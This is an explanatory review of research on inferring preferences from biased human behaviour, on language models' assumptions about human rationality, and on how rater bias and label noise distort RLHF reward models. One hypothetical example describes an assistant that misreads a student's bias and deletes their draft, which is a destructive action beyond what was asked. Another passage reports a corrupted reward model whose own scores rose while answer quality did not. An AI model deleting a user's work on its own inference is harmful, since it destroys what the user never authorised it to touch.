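In the Boltzmann version of naive planning, these two people are equally likely to make any given choice. A reminder to go to the gym would help the one who wants to get fit and annoy the other. Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity arises in almost any task of limited length, even with unlimited data. Observing people in several settings can reduce it. For example, if the benefits of exercise came at the same time as the effort, only the person who wants to get fit would usually exercise.

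### Learning a bias or assuming it

Evans and colleagues chose the possible biases in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried to learn them from data instead. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied what an observer gains by knowing a person's bias. *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) modelled people who plan sensibly but forget what they have seen.

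| Approach | What goes in | What the observer infers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned bias (Shah and colleagues) | behaviour on many similar tasks, plus known goals for some tasks or an assumption that people plan fairly well | the planner and the rewards | people may have different biases in different tasks |
| Assumed bias (*Human irrationality*) | behaviour and a model of the bias | the rewards | the assumed bias may be the wrong kind |
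| Limited memory (Zhu and colleagues) | behaviour, the person's goal, the rules of the environment and a general model of forgetting | how fast the person forgets and what they now believe | the observer must already know the goal |

Shah and colleagues simulated walkers on small maps with rewards in some squares. One walker planned perfectly, and the other five were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each also had a noisy version. A neural network learned to imitate the walkers' planning, and the researchers then worked backwards from the walkers' behaviour to the rewards. They scored each method by how much a perfect planner would earn if it relied on the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum:

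| Observer's model of the walker | Average without noise | Average with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned by starting from good planning | 87% | 86% |
| Network, Boltzmann model assumed | 75% | 85% |
| Network, perfect planning assumed | 87% | 47% |
| Exact calculation, perfect planning assumed | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. This was true for the walkers without noise, where an exact calculation did best even though it wrongly assumed that all of them planned perfectly, but with noise the same calculation did far worse than the learned models. Learning also depended on a good starting assumption. When the researchers neither trained the network to plan well first nor gave it any known rewards, its average score was at most 3%, which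 is consistent with the proof that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate preferences from errors.

These results reflect the neural planners of 2019, and later studies have tended to build in more knowledge of how people think. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, a walker has to look at an object at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and then turn towards the matching object at the top. At each step, it has a fixed chance of forgetting each stored sighting of the object. A walker with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the matching object. With a 40% chance of forgetting, the walker looks for longer, and with a 70% chance, it goes back to check. If the walker always forgets, it doesn't look and turns at random, which an observer might mistake for not caring about reaching the matching object.

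Zhu and colleagues could estimate the forgetting rate from the walker's movements, and the average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. Their observer knows the rules of the maze, the walker's goal and everything the walker has seen. This knowledge explains the apparent conflict with Biechy and colleagues' finding that some biased users look exactly like unbiased ones however long an observer watches.

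*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) also treats the reward as known. Its method reliably recovered the attention habits of simulated agents across 215 combinations of settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both preferences and errors, including lapses, a habit of repeating choices and a tendency to look only one step ahead. However, its subjects are language models, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on people.

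### Mistakes can reveal preferences

*Human irrationality* reports that a biased person can be easier to understand than a perfectly rational one, provided that the observer knows the bias. In one simulation, a driver may care a lot or a little about speed. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two other cars in either case, so merging doesn't show how much the driver cares about speed. But a short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road.

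With four possible sets of preferences, the observer's score for the far-sighted driver was equivalent to giving the true set a 25% probability, the same as guessing, while its score for the most short-sighted driver was equivalent to about 50%. In a separate test on 20 small random problems, every bias except one based on prospect theory made preferences easier to infer at some strength, given enough data.

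Random errors can be informative too. A traveller who always picks the better flight reveals which one they prefer, but not by how much. If the traveller instead follows the Boltzmann model with a known β, we can infer the strength of the preference from how often they pick the worse flight.

This advantage can disappear if the observer misunderstands the mistakes. When the simulated people had systematic biases but the observer assumed the Boltzmann model, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Observers that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or that confused two forms of short-sightedness, still did better than the Boltzmann model in many cases. The results come entirely from simulations, because scoring the inferences required knowing each person's true preferences.

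### What happens when the user model is wrong

Shah and colleagues give an example of how assuming a plausible but wrong bias could mislead an assistant. A student expects a paper to take two weeks and starts it a month before the deadline, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that tried to explain this by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

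Since no model of people is perfect, an assistant's designer needs to know how much harm a small inaccuracy can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it can do great harm in the worst case. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, then for any assumed model and any set of observations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose rewards the observer gets badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by making their behaviour depart from the model at exactly the actions the observer recorded, a coincidence that is unlikely to occur by chance.

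Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result for people whose choices respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × model error

Here the model error is the divergence between the model's choice probabilities and the person's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when a change in the reward would change the person's choice probabilities more. Halving the model error halves the limit on the reward error. The proof assumes that the data are enough to identify the reward, but the gym example shows that they are not always enough. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates the regularity condition.

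They also tested the idea with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The observer inferred the pad's position from how the players flew. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, so an observer that assumed expert flying would misplace the pad. The inferred position became more accurate as the researchers moved the observer's model from an expert pilot towards one that imitated these players. This is evidence from real people, but the unknown was a single number set by the experimenters, which is much simpler than a person's own preferences.

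Results are less reassuring when the range of possible rewards is broader. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for the usual models, even a slight mistake about the discount rate, or about how the environment responds to actions, means that a reward function can fit the behaviour under the wrong model and still be far from the true one. Hong and colleagues found that similar mistakes made estimates only gradually worse, probably because their observer had just one number to estimate. An assistant is therefore safer estimating how much a traveller would pay to save an hour than considering every goal the traveller might have.

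### When the Boltzmann model is the safer choice

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that inference with the Boltzmann model is robust to several kinds of error in the model, while inference that assumes perfect choices is robust to none.

One of these is a wrong value of β. Suppose a traveller picks the better of two flights 73% of the time, which means that β times the difference in value is 1. If β is 1 but the observer assumes 5, it infers a difference of 0.2 instead of 1. It shrinks every other difference by the same factor, so the traveller's rankings and trade-offs stay the same. But this holds only if the observer has seen enough choices to know the 73% rate. With a single booking, setting β too high makes the observer overconfident about the traveller's preferences.

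Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found a similar advantage in interpreting behaviour simply. People sometimes choose in order to teach an assistant what they want. For example, a traveller might pick an unusually expensive direct flight to make it obvious that they hate layovers. An assistant that expects such lessons can learn more from each choice, but it will read too much into choices that weren't meant to teach it. Milli and Dragan proved that taking choices literally is more robust when the assistant may be wrong about whether people are teaching, and experiments with human data supported this.

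### How much should an assistant assume?

The best argument for detailed models of bias is that systematic errors, unlike noise, don't average out as an assistant gathers data. The simulations in *Human irrationality* suggest that a roughly correct model of the bias often helps, so designers don't have to wait for a complete theory of human error.

The argument for assuming less about users' biases is that the designer seldom knows which bias a particular user has. About half of US adults may not be loss averse, and people's present bias depends on what they are deciding about. Each extra bias in a model also gives it another way to explain the same behaviour. Published comparisons probably overstate how well detailed models work, because in most of them the researchers gave the simulated users biases that their methods could represent, while real users will also make errors that the methods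 leave out.

An assistant can reduce the risk by considering several explanations, including the Boltzmann model. It should favour a specific bias as the explanation only when it has evidence from situations where the user's goal is clear. If a traveller repeatedly misses flights that they were trying to catch, the assistant has good reason to think that they underestimate journey times. A long record of cheap bookings with layovers is weaker evidence of bias, because the traveller may just want to save money. Horter and colleagues propose a simpler compromise, which keeps the Boltzmann model but lowers β where bias is likely.

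### Assistants that advise biased users

An assistant can also limit the harm from a wrong model by giving advice and leaving the decision to the user. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2023), De Peuter and Kaski designed an assistant that suggests one action at a time and learns about the user's goals and biases from each response. In their model, the user first thinks of an action and then compares it with the suggestion. The better the suggestion seems to the user, the more likely they are to switch.

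One of their tests was planning a day trip from 100 possible attractions. About half of the simulated users had what De Peuter and Kaski call an anchoring bias, which made them refuse to add any attraction more than 500 metres from their current route. If such a user rejects a museum 700 metres away, an assistant that ignores the bias may conclude that they dislike museums. An assistant that allows for the bias can suggest a museum 200 metres away and learn more from the answer. From 18 interactions onwards, users with this assistant had better trips than users with assistants that learned their goals and took over some or all of the planning. After 11 interactions, the assistant also did better than versions that assumed that all users had the bias or that none did.

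The other test was managing the stock of a shop whose owner was too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. Simulated owners scored 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with advice, a gain of 50%. Among the methods that learned the owner's goals and then took over the decisions, the best scored 165.6. An assistant that knew the goals from the start and made all the decisions scored 187.6.

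Most of these gains don't measure the value of modelling bias. The method that scored 165.6 also inferred the owner's bias, so it scored about 20 points lower because it took over instead of advising. Better evidence for modelling bias is that the advisory assistant did significantly worse when De Peuter and Kaski replaced its estimate of the bias with a fixed assumption. Advice worked well partly because the simulated users usually rejected bad suggestions. Users whose bias makes them accept bad advice lose that protection unless the assistant models that bias.

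Zhu and colleagues' assistant can remind a simulated walker of what they saw or, for a larger penalty, tell them which way to go. It learned to leave walkers with good memories mostly alone, remind moderately forgetful ones more often, and give directions to those who would forget a reminder immediately.

Neither team tested its assistant on real people. De Peuter and Kaski's simulated users also followed the decision model that the assistant used to interpret them, so the experiments don't show how well it would work for a user who makes decisions differently.

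## What do language models assume about human decisions?

Researchers wrote the user models in the previous section as explicit formulas. A language model has no such formula for human choice, but it learns how people behave from vast amounts of text, and researchers can test which assumptions its answers reflect. In many of these tests, the answers implied that people are more rational than they are, although the result varies with the model and with how the researchers asked.

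The tests measure several abilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a traveller keeps booking long layovers because they underestimate how tired they will be:

| | What the model does | With this traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning irrationally | makes an error of its own | recommends a different flight depending on how the site words the price difference |
| Imitating an irrational person | reproduces the person's error | predicts that the traveller will book another layover |
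| Understanding an irrational person | works out what the person wants despite the error | concludes that the traveller would be happier with a short connection |

A model can have one of these abilities without having another. A model that ignores misleading wording may wrongly predict that the traveller will ignore it too, and a model that predicts every booking may still be wrong about what the traveller wants.

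### Predicting people's gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human answers in choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 choices between two gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 on 9,831 of these problems. Their developers have since replaced all five models.

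In the prediction tasks, the models predicted which gamble a person would choose, or what share of people would choose each one. In the simulation task, they took the place of a participant and chose a gamble themselves. The models answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

The standard of rationality was expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. By this standard, everyone should prefer an 80% chance of 4,000, which is worth 3,200, to the guaranteed 3,000 that most people chose in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment.

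| | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o predicting, immediate answer | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o predicting, after reasoning | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o simulating, after reasoning | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

After reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would almost always choose the gamble with the higher expected value. These predictions tracked people's choices better than those it made without reasoning, but for GPT-4-Turbo and both Llama models, reasoning increased the average squared error. These models gave the same answer every time they reasoned about a problem, which amounts to predicting that everyone will choose the same gamble. GPT-4-Turbo's error fell when it was asked to estimate the share of people who would choose each gamble instead.

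The prompts may have exaggerated the effect by describing the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages a calculation of expected value. GPT-4o could also predict less rational choices when the prompt suggested them. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict a monkey's choices, the answers it gave after reasoning had a correlation of 0.63 with real human choices, compared with about 0.54 when the prompt described a man or woman of a given age.

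### Inferring tastes from choices

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, inferring what someone likes from what they choose. They borrowed an experiment in which people saw 47 choices between bags of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular colour. Someone who takes one black sweet over a bag of four other colours probably likes black a lot, whereas taking the only bag available gives no evidence of what they like.

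With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking when the items were sweets and 0.87 when they were electric shocks. The human rankings were very close to those based on the Boltzmann model, which allows only for random errors. People therefore interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are, and the models did the same.

Liu and colleagues compared the models' inferences with people's inferences and with rational formulas, not with what the choosers really liked, so this agreement doesn't show that the inferences were correct. It may even make a model's mistakes harder to notice. If an assistant concludes from five bookings that a traveller doesn't mind layovers, a human reviewer who sees the same bookings may well agree. People can do better when they know more about someone. For example, observers who knew that a walker usually went to the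 café attributed the walker's choice of a doughnut to temptation.

Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict how others would gamble, so they could not compare the models' forecasts with human ones. They cite earlier research in which people expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than those others actually were, which suggests that human forecasters make a similar mistake.

### Do newer models behave differently?

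Later tests mostly examine models' own choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people variations on three pairs of gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with expected value at 0.86 to 1, compared with below 0.5 for leading conversational models such as GPT-4.1. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the gambles were ones on which people tend to depart from expected value.

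No leading model closely matched the human participants; the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with them. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning pushed models towards expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless prompted to do otherwise.

These results don't directly show what newer models predict people will do. But simulation and prediction gave similar results in Liu and colleagues' tests, so a designer shouldn't assume that a model that reasons better will also predict users better.

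Models can also depart from human behaviour in other ways. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini simulated survey respondents who were more risk-averse than the real ones, and the mismatch was larger when the models worked in Chinese. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models treated likely events as even likelier and unlikely ones as even less likely, which is the opposite of the distortion prospect theory describes in people. Adding a fixed amount of irrationality to a model's predictions would therefore not make them match human behaviour.

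### Number-guessing games

In games that economists call beauty contests, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to some fraction of the average wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to guessing which faces other people will find prettiest. Suppose the target is half the average. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is about 25. If everyone works that out, the best guess is about 12, and if everyone keeps reasoning this way, they all guess 0.

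Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, ran five models through 16 versions of the game that earlier researchers had played with people. The table gives average guesses in two of them. Dividing a guess by the target fraction shows roughly what average the player must have expected, if they were trying to win:

| | Guess, target half | Expected average | Guess, target two-thirds | Expected average |
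|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 27 | 54 | 37 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 41 | 22 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 39 | 22 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 25 | 16 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 18 | 15 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Every model guessed lower than the students, so Alekseenko and colleagues concluded that models treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* adds that the models often lose by playing "too smart".

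The table only partly supports that. To win, a player has to predict the real average, which was 27 in the first game and 37 in the second. In the first game, Claude was nearly right, the two GPT models underestimated their opponents' sophistication, and only Gemini and Llama clearly overestimated it. In the second game, all five models expected too low an average. The prompt told each model that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, so a low guess may reflect a failure to play the part of a student as well as a wrong belief about students.

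The models adjusted their guesses to their opponents. When the target was half the average guess, Claude guessed about 5 against people who score well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, and 21 against people who score badly. But none of the models identified that the lower number always wins in a two-player game, which makes 0 unbeatable. Most people miss this too. The models therefore made a reasoning error while assuming that their opponents would reason well.

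Results also depend on the model and the set-up. Small versions of Llama often guessed higher than people. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025), models playing against each other reasoned through fewer steps than people had in earlier experiments.

### Models trained on human choices

If ordinary language models predict people poorly, an obvious remedy is to train them on what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and called the result Centaur. Their training data, Psych-101, consists of written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

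Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64% to the response a person actually gave, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for specialised psychological models, including one based on prospect theory. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

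Centaur also predicted people better than Llama did in experiments outside its training data, including one on logical reasoning, a subject that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out. In a test based on economic games, it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time but artificial players only 35% of the time, so it had learned something specific to people.

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism that produces the behaviour. A theory of memory should rule out some results, such as memories that grow easier to recall over time. The method behind Centaur could fit that pattern as easily as the real one if the training data contained it. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according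 to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four experiments, so that Centaur received only a record of what participants had done so far. It still predicted their choices better than the specialised models in all four, and in two of them it did so even when given only the sequence of choices. Centaur may have been relying on regularities in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat the previous answer. But it predicted better with the full instructions, so it did use them when they were available.

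The lack of an explanation may not matter if an assistant only has to forecast behaviour. It matters more if the assistant has to advise someone in a situation unlike those in the data, where a habit of repeating answers may no longer hold.

### Does predicting errors reveal preferences?

Even if Centaur predicted people's choices perfectly, it would not show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it could predict every move Ana makes without showing whether she wants to win. Centaur is also trained to reproduce human responses whether or not they were mistakes. An assistant that booked whatever Centaur predicted would give the traveller another long layover.

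Accurate prediction could still help an assistant infer preferences. The assistant could use the model to predict what the traveller would book if the site showed the total journey time, or if they had an hour to decide. A prediction that differed from the traveller's usual choice would be evidence that the usual choice is a mistake, provided the assistant assumes that people choose better with more information or time. The predictions would also have to be accurate for conditions the traveller may never have faced, where relying on superficial patterns would be most harmful.

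### Language models' own biases

A model's own errors can distort its interpretation of a user even if it has detailed knowledge of human psychology. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 Americans on moral dilemmas such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, they were biased towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas taken from an online forum.

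A language model's bias towards answering "no" could affect what an assistant infers about its user as well as the advice it gives. For example, the model might answer "no" both when asked whether a traveller minds layovers and when asked whether the traveller is indifferent to them. A designer can detect this by asking both questions and checking that the answers are consistent.

Some models lean towards answering "yes" and others towards "no". *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested forecasts of scientific results. GPT-4o was right on 19% of questions where the answer was "yes" and 77% where it was "no". GPT-5.4, a later model, was right on 64% and 40% respectively, which is a slight lean towards "yes". A correction tuned to one model could therefore make a later model's forecasts worse.

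Results from broader benchmarks are mixed. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models and found answers consistent with a human bias in 18% to 57% of situations. Larger models showed less bias, as did models given more detailed prompts. In *Rationality Check!* (2025), GPT-4o and several other models were less prone than people to most decision-making biases, but not to base-rate neglect in problems about causes. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models were more sensitive than people to whether a gamble was worded as a gain or a loss, while reasoning models were barely affected.

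Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that bias grows from one generation of models to the next. This is hard to reconcile with the results on gambles, but they study social judgements, which often involve no calculation. Progress on one kind of bias may be little evidence of progress on the other.

Even when a model's errors look human, they may have different causes. *CogBias* (2026), another benchmark, uses "bias" only for behaviour that resembles a human bias, and attributes that behaviour to statistical patterns in the training data. A model that is swayed by an anchor is therefore no better able to explain why a traveller is swayed by one.

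Training a language model to be a chatbot may be one source of these biases. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes an experiment in which Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version favoured inaction and leaned towards "no", but neither the version without chatbot training nor Centaur did. Maier concluded that developers cannot rely on people's ratings of a model's answers to detect such biases, and should test whether the model answers equivalent questions consistently.

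## What happens when an assistant is trained on biased judgements?

Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly by asking people, called raters, which of its answers are better and training it to produce more like those. If the raters share a bias, the assistant can learn it and pass it on to every user. Giving less weight to suspicious judgements can prevent much of the damage, but so far researchers have shown this only on questions with a known right answer.

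### From pairs of answers to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers. Raters see a request with two answers and pick the one they think is better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. They then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

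The reward model relies on the Boltzmann model of choice, known as the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

Here r is an answer's score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so the loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. With β at its usual value of 1, the formula treats every rater as equally reliable on every comparison.

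Suppose a traveller has a non-refundable $420 ticket and no longer wants to go. An assistant could explain that the money is gone either way, or advise going so as not to waste it. If 75% of raters fall for the sunk-cost fallacy and pick the second answer, the loss is lowest when that answer scores 1.1 points higher. Setting β to 0.1 would widen the gap to 11 points, but the biased answer would still score higher. In the last stage of training, an assistant trained to maximise the score may then give the biased answer almost every time, more often than the raters chose it.

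The method also assumes that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that developers should check this before deciding how to combine raters' answers.

### Choice blindness

People often fail to notice when someone swaps the option they chose for the one they rejected. Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated this choice blindness in 2005 with pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants picked the face they found more attractive, then received the photograph and explained their choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants spotted 13% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected at the end, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some participants justified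 their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried a similar trick on people doing the work of RLHF raters. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of their choices, they explained their decision on a page that showed the answer they had selected. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 people missed all four.

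One participant had picked an answer about how the planet Venus, the "morning star", came to be associated with the devil. The page then showed the other answer in its place, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In 42 of the 200 cases, people drew on details from the substituted answer. In 69 cases they described the answer they had originally chosen without mentioning the swap, and in 71 they were too vague to tell which answer they were describing.

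The 91% figure doesn't measure how often raters choose wrongly. Participants chose before the swap, so an ordinary rating system would have recorded their choices correctly. Someone can choose an answer for a good reason and later forget which one they chose, or decide not to report what looks like a website fault. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also reports evidence, partly from pupil size, that people detect some swaps without reporting them.

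Wu argues that detection makes no difference if raters don't report it, because rating platforms record only clicks. That is true if something else has corrupted the labels, as happened with UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. A scoring bug went unnoticed for months, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. The study suggests that raters would be unlikely to catch such a fault even if they were shown their recorded choices. It also shows that a rater's explanation is weak evidence of why they chose an answer.

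Replacing human raters with language models does not reliably solve the problem. Wu calmly but falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some models apparently relied on their earlier explanations to reject the claim. When DeepSeek-R1 had given its choice without an explanation, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

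### Do raters give the same answer twice?

Repeating a question tests more directly whether the original choice was stable. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets in which people scored AI conversations or the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. In the first, when the same person rated two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of pairs. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

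Some requests in the second dataset had the same meaning but different wording. Most ratings of these were fairly stable, with raters scoring them within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but the scores were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request worded differently.

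These inconsistencies may not average out. The less consistent half of raters in the second dataset scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The remaining raters were not necessarily right. Someone who marks every request as extremely harmful is perfectly consistent, and such raters could account for part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

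### How many wrong labels does it take?

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of 160,800 human comparisons from a public dataset, then trained two reward models on the altered data. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the same drop took 33%.

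The standard check, accuracy, is the share of new pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer a higher score. It started at about 67% for the smaller model and barely moved at first:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Pairs ranked differently from the model with no swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Simple arithmetic explains much of the contrast between the score gap and accuracy. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the better of two answers, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. Swapping 19% of the labels at random reduces the majority to 75% and halves the gap to 1.1. Most labels still favor the better answer, so accuracy doesn't change.

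As the table shows, the corrupted models ranked some answers differently as well as shrinking the gaps between them. Shrinking every gap in proportion would do little harm on its own, because the order of the answers would stay the same. The corrupted models also relied more on superficial features. When half of the labels were swapped, which leaves no information about quality, the reward model tended to score longer answers higher.

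Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and used the model trained without swaps to grade the choices. The model trained with half its labels swapped chose answers that were no better than random ones. Yet its own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. The grader agreed with human raters only about two-thirds of the time.

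### Why errors on close calls do the most damage

Errors do more harm when they fall on pairs with similar scores. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest score gaps or those with the smallest. Swapping the pairs with the largest gaps left the reward signal largely intact, but swapping those with the smallest nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the smaller model ranked 40% of pairs differently from the model trained without swaps, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random.

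Part of the reason is that a reward model learns most from pairs of answers it still scores about equally. When the chosen answer already scores 3 points higher, a correct label adjusts the scores only a tenth as strongly as it would if they were equal. Much of what the model learns therefore comes from correct labels on close calls, and swapping those labels trains it to prefer the worse answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong label on a clear pair adjusts the scores even more strongly. The rest of the data probably corrects that kind of error more easily, since many other examples show that a polite answer beats an abusive one, while few bear on a subtle distinction.

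Real errors probably do concentrate on close calls. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiments, people changed their answers almost only when neither option was clearly better. But Wu's test was harsher than ordinary uncertainty because it reversed all the closest pairs, while a rater who guessed would get half of them right. The test more closely resembles a bias shared by raters, such as preferring the more confident answer whenever they can't judge the content.

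### Giving less weight to judgements that look biased

Horter and colleagues, who propose lowering β where bias is likely, give each judgement its own value of β. A language model acting as a judge reads the request, the two answers and the rater's pick, and estimates the probability D that the pick reflects a cognitive bias. Then:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The logistic function is the same as σ above. β is 0.5 when D equals the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises past θ. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a pick that looks biased, with D = 0.8, gets a β of logistic(−3), or about 0.05. A pick with D = 0.2 gets logistic(3), or about 0.95.

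Suppose three raters advise the traveller to use the $420 ticket and one says the money is gone either way. When the two answers' scores are equal, each judgement pulls on them in proportion to its β. The three biased judgements have a combined pull of 0.15, compared with 0.95 for the unbiased one, so the unbiased answer gets the higher score. With these settings, about 20 biased judgements would balance one unbiased judgement.

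The method assesses the rater's pick as well as the question. A person with statistical training may answer the Linda problem correctly, and discarding that judgement because the question is known to mislead people would waste good evidence. In a small test with 21 questions, setting β from the question alone led to unbiased answers 9% of the time, about the same as ordinary training. Setting it from both the question and the pick raised this to 55%.

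The main test used multiple-choice questions covering 29 biases, with each question reduced to one unbiased and one biased answer. Horter and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of biased and unbiased labels. Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Unbiased answers, β fixed at 1 | Unbiased answers, β adjusted |
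|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the middle row, 75% of the labels were biased, but after ordinary training the model gave biased answers about 98% of the time. Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did no better. With β adjusted, the model did better than before training, and its score on a separate test of truthfulness did not change significantly.

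### Limits of the method

Horter and colleagues simulated all the raters in these experiments by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of cases. Real raters' biases vary in strength, and their judgements also reflect inattention, differences in taste and different ideas of what makes an answer good.

The questions also had textbook answers, so the researchers could tell which judgements were errors. Relying on a textbook answer is reasonable for the Linda problem, but many requests to an assistant don't have one. If the judge mistakes a rater's sensible caution for loss aversion, training will discount a legitimate preference.

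Success depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, adjusting β raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. For some biases, the judge tended to mistake the unbiased answer for the biased one, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples per bias to detect this and reverse its verdicts.

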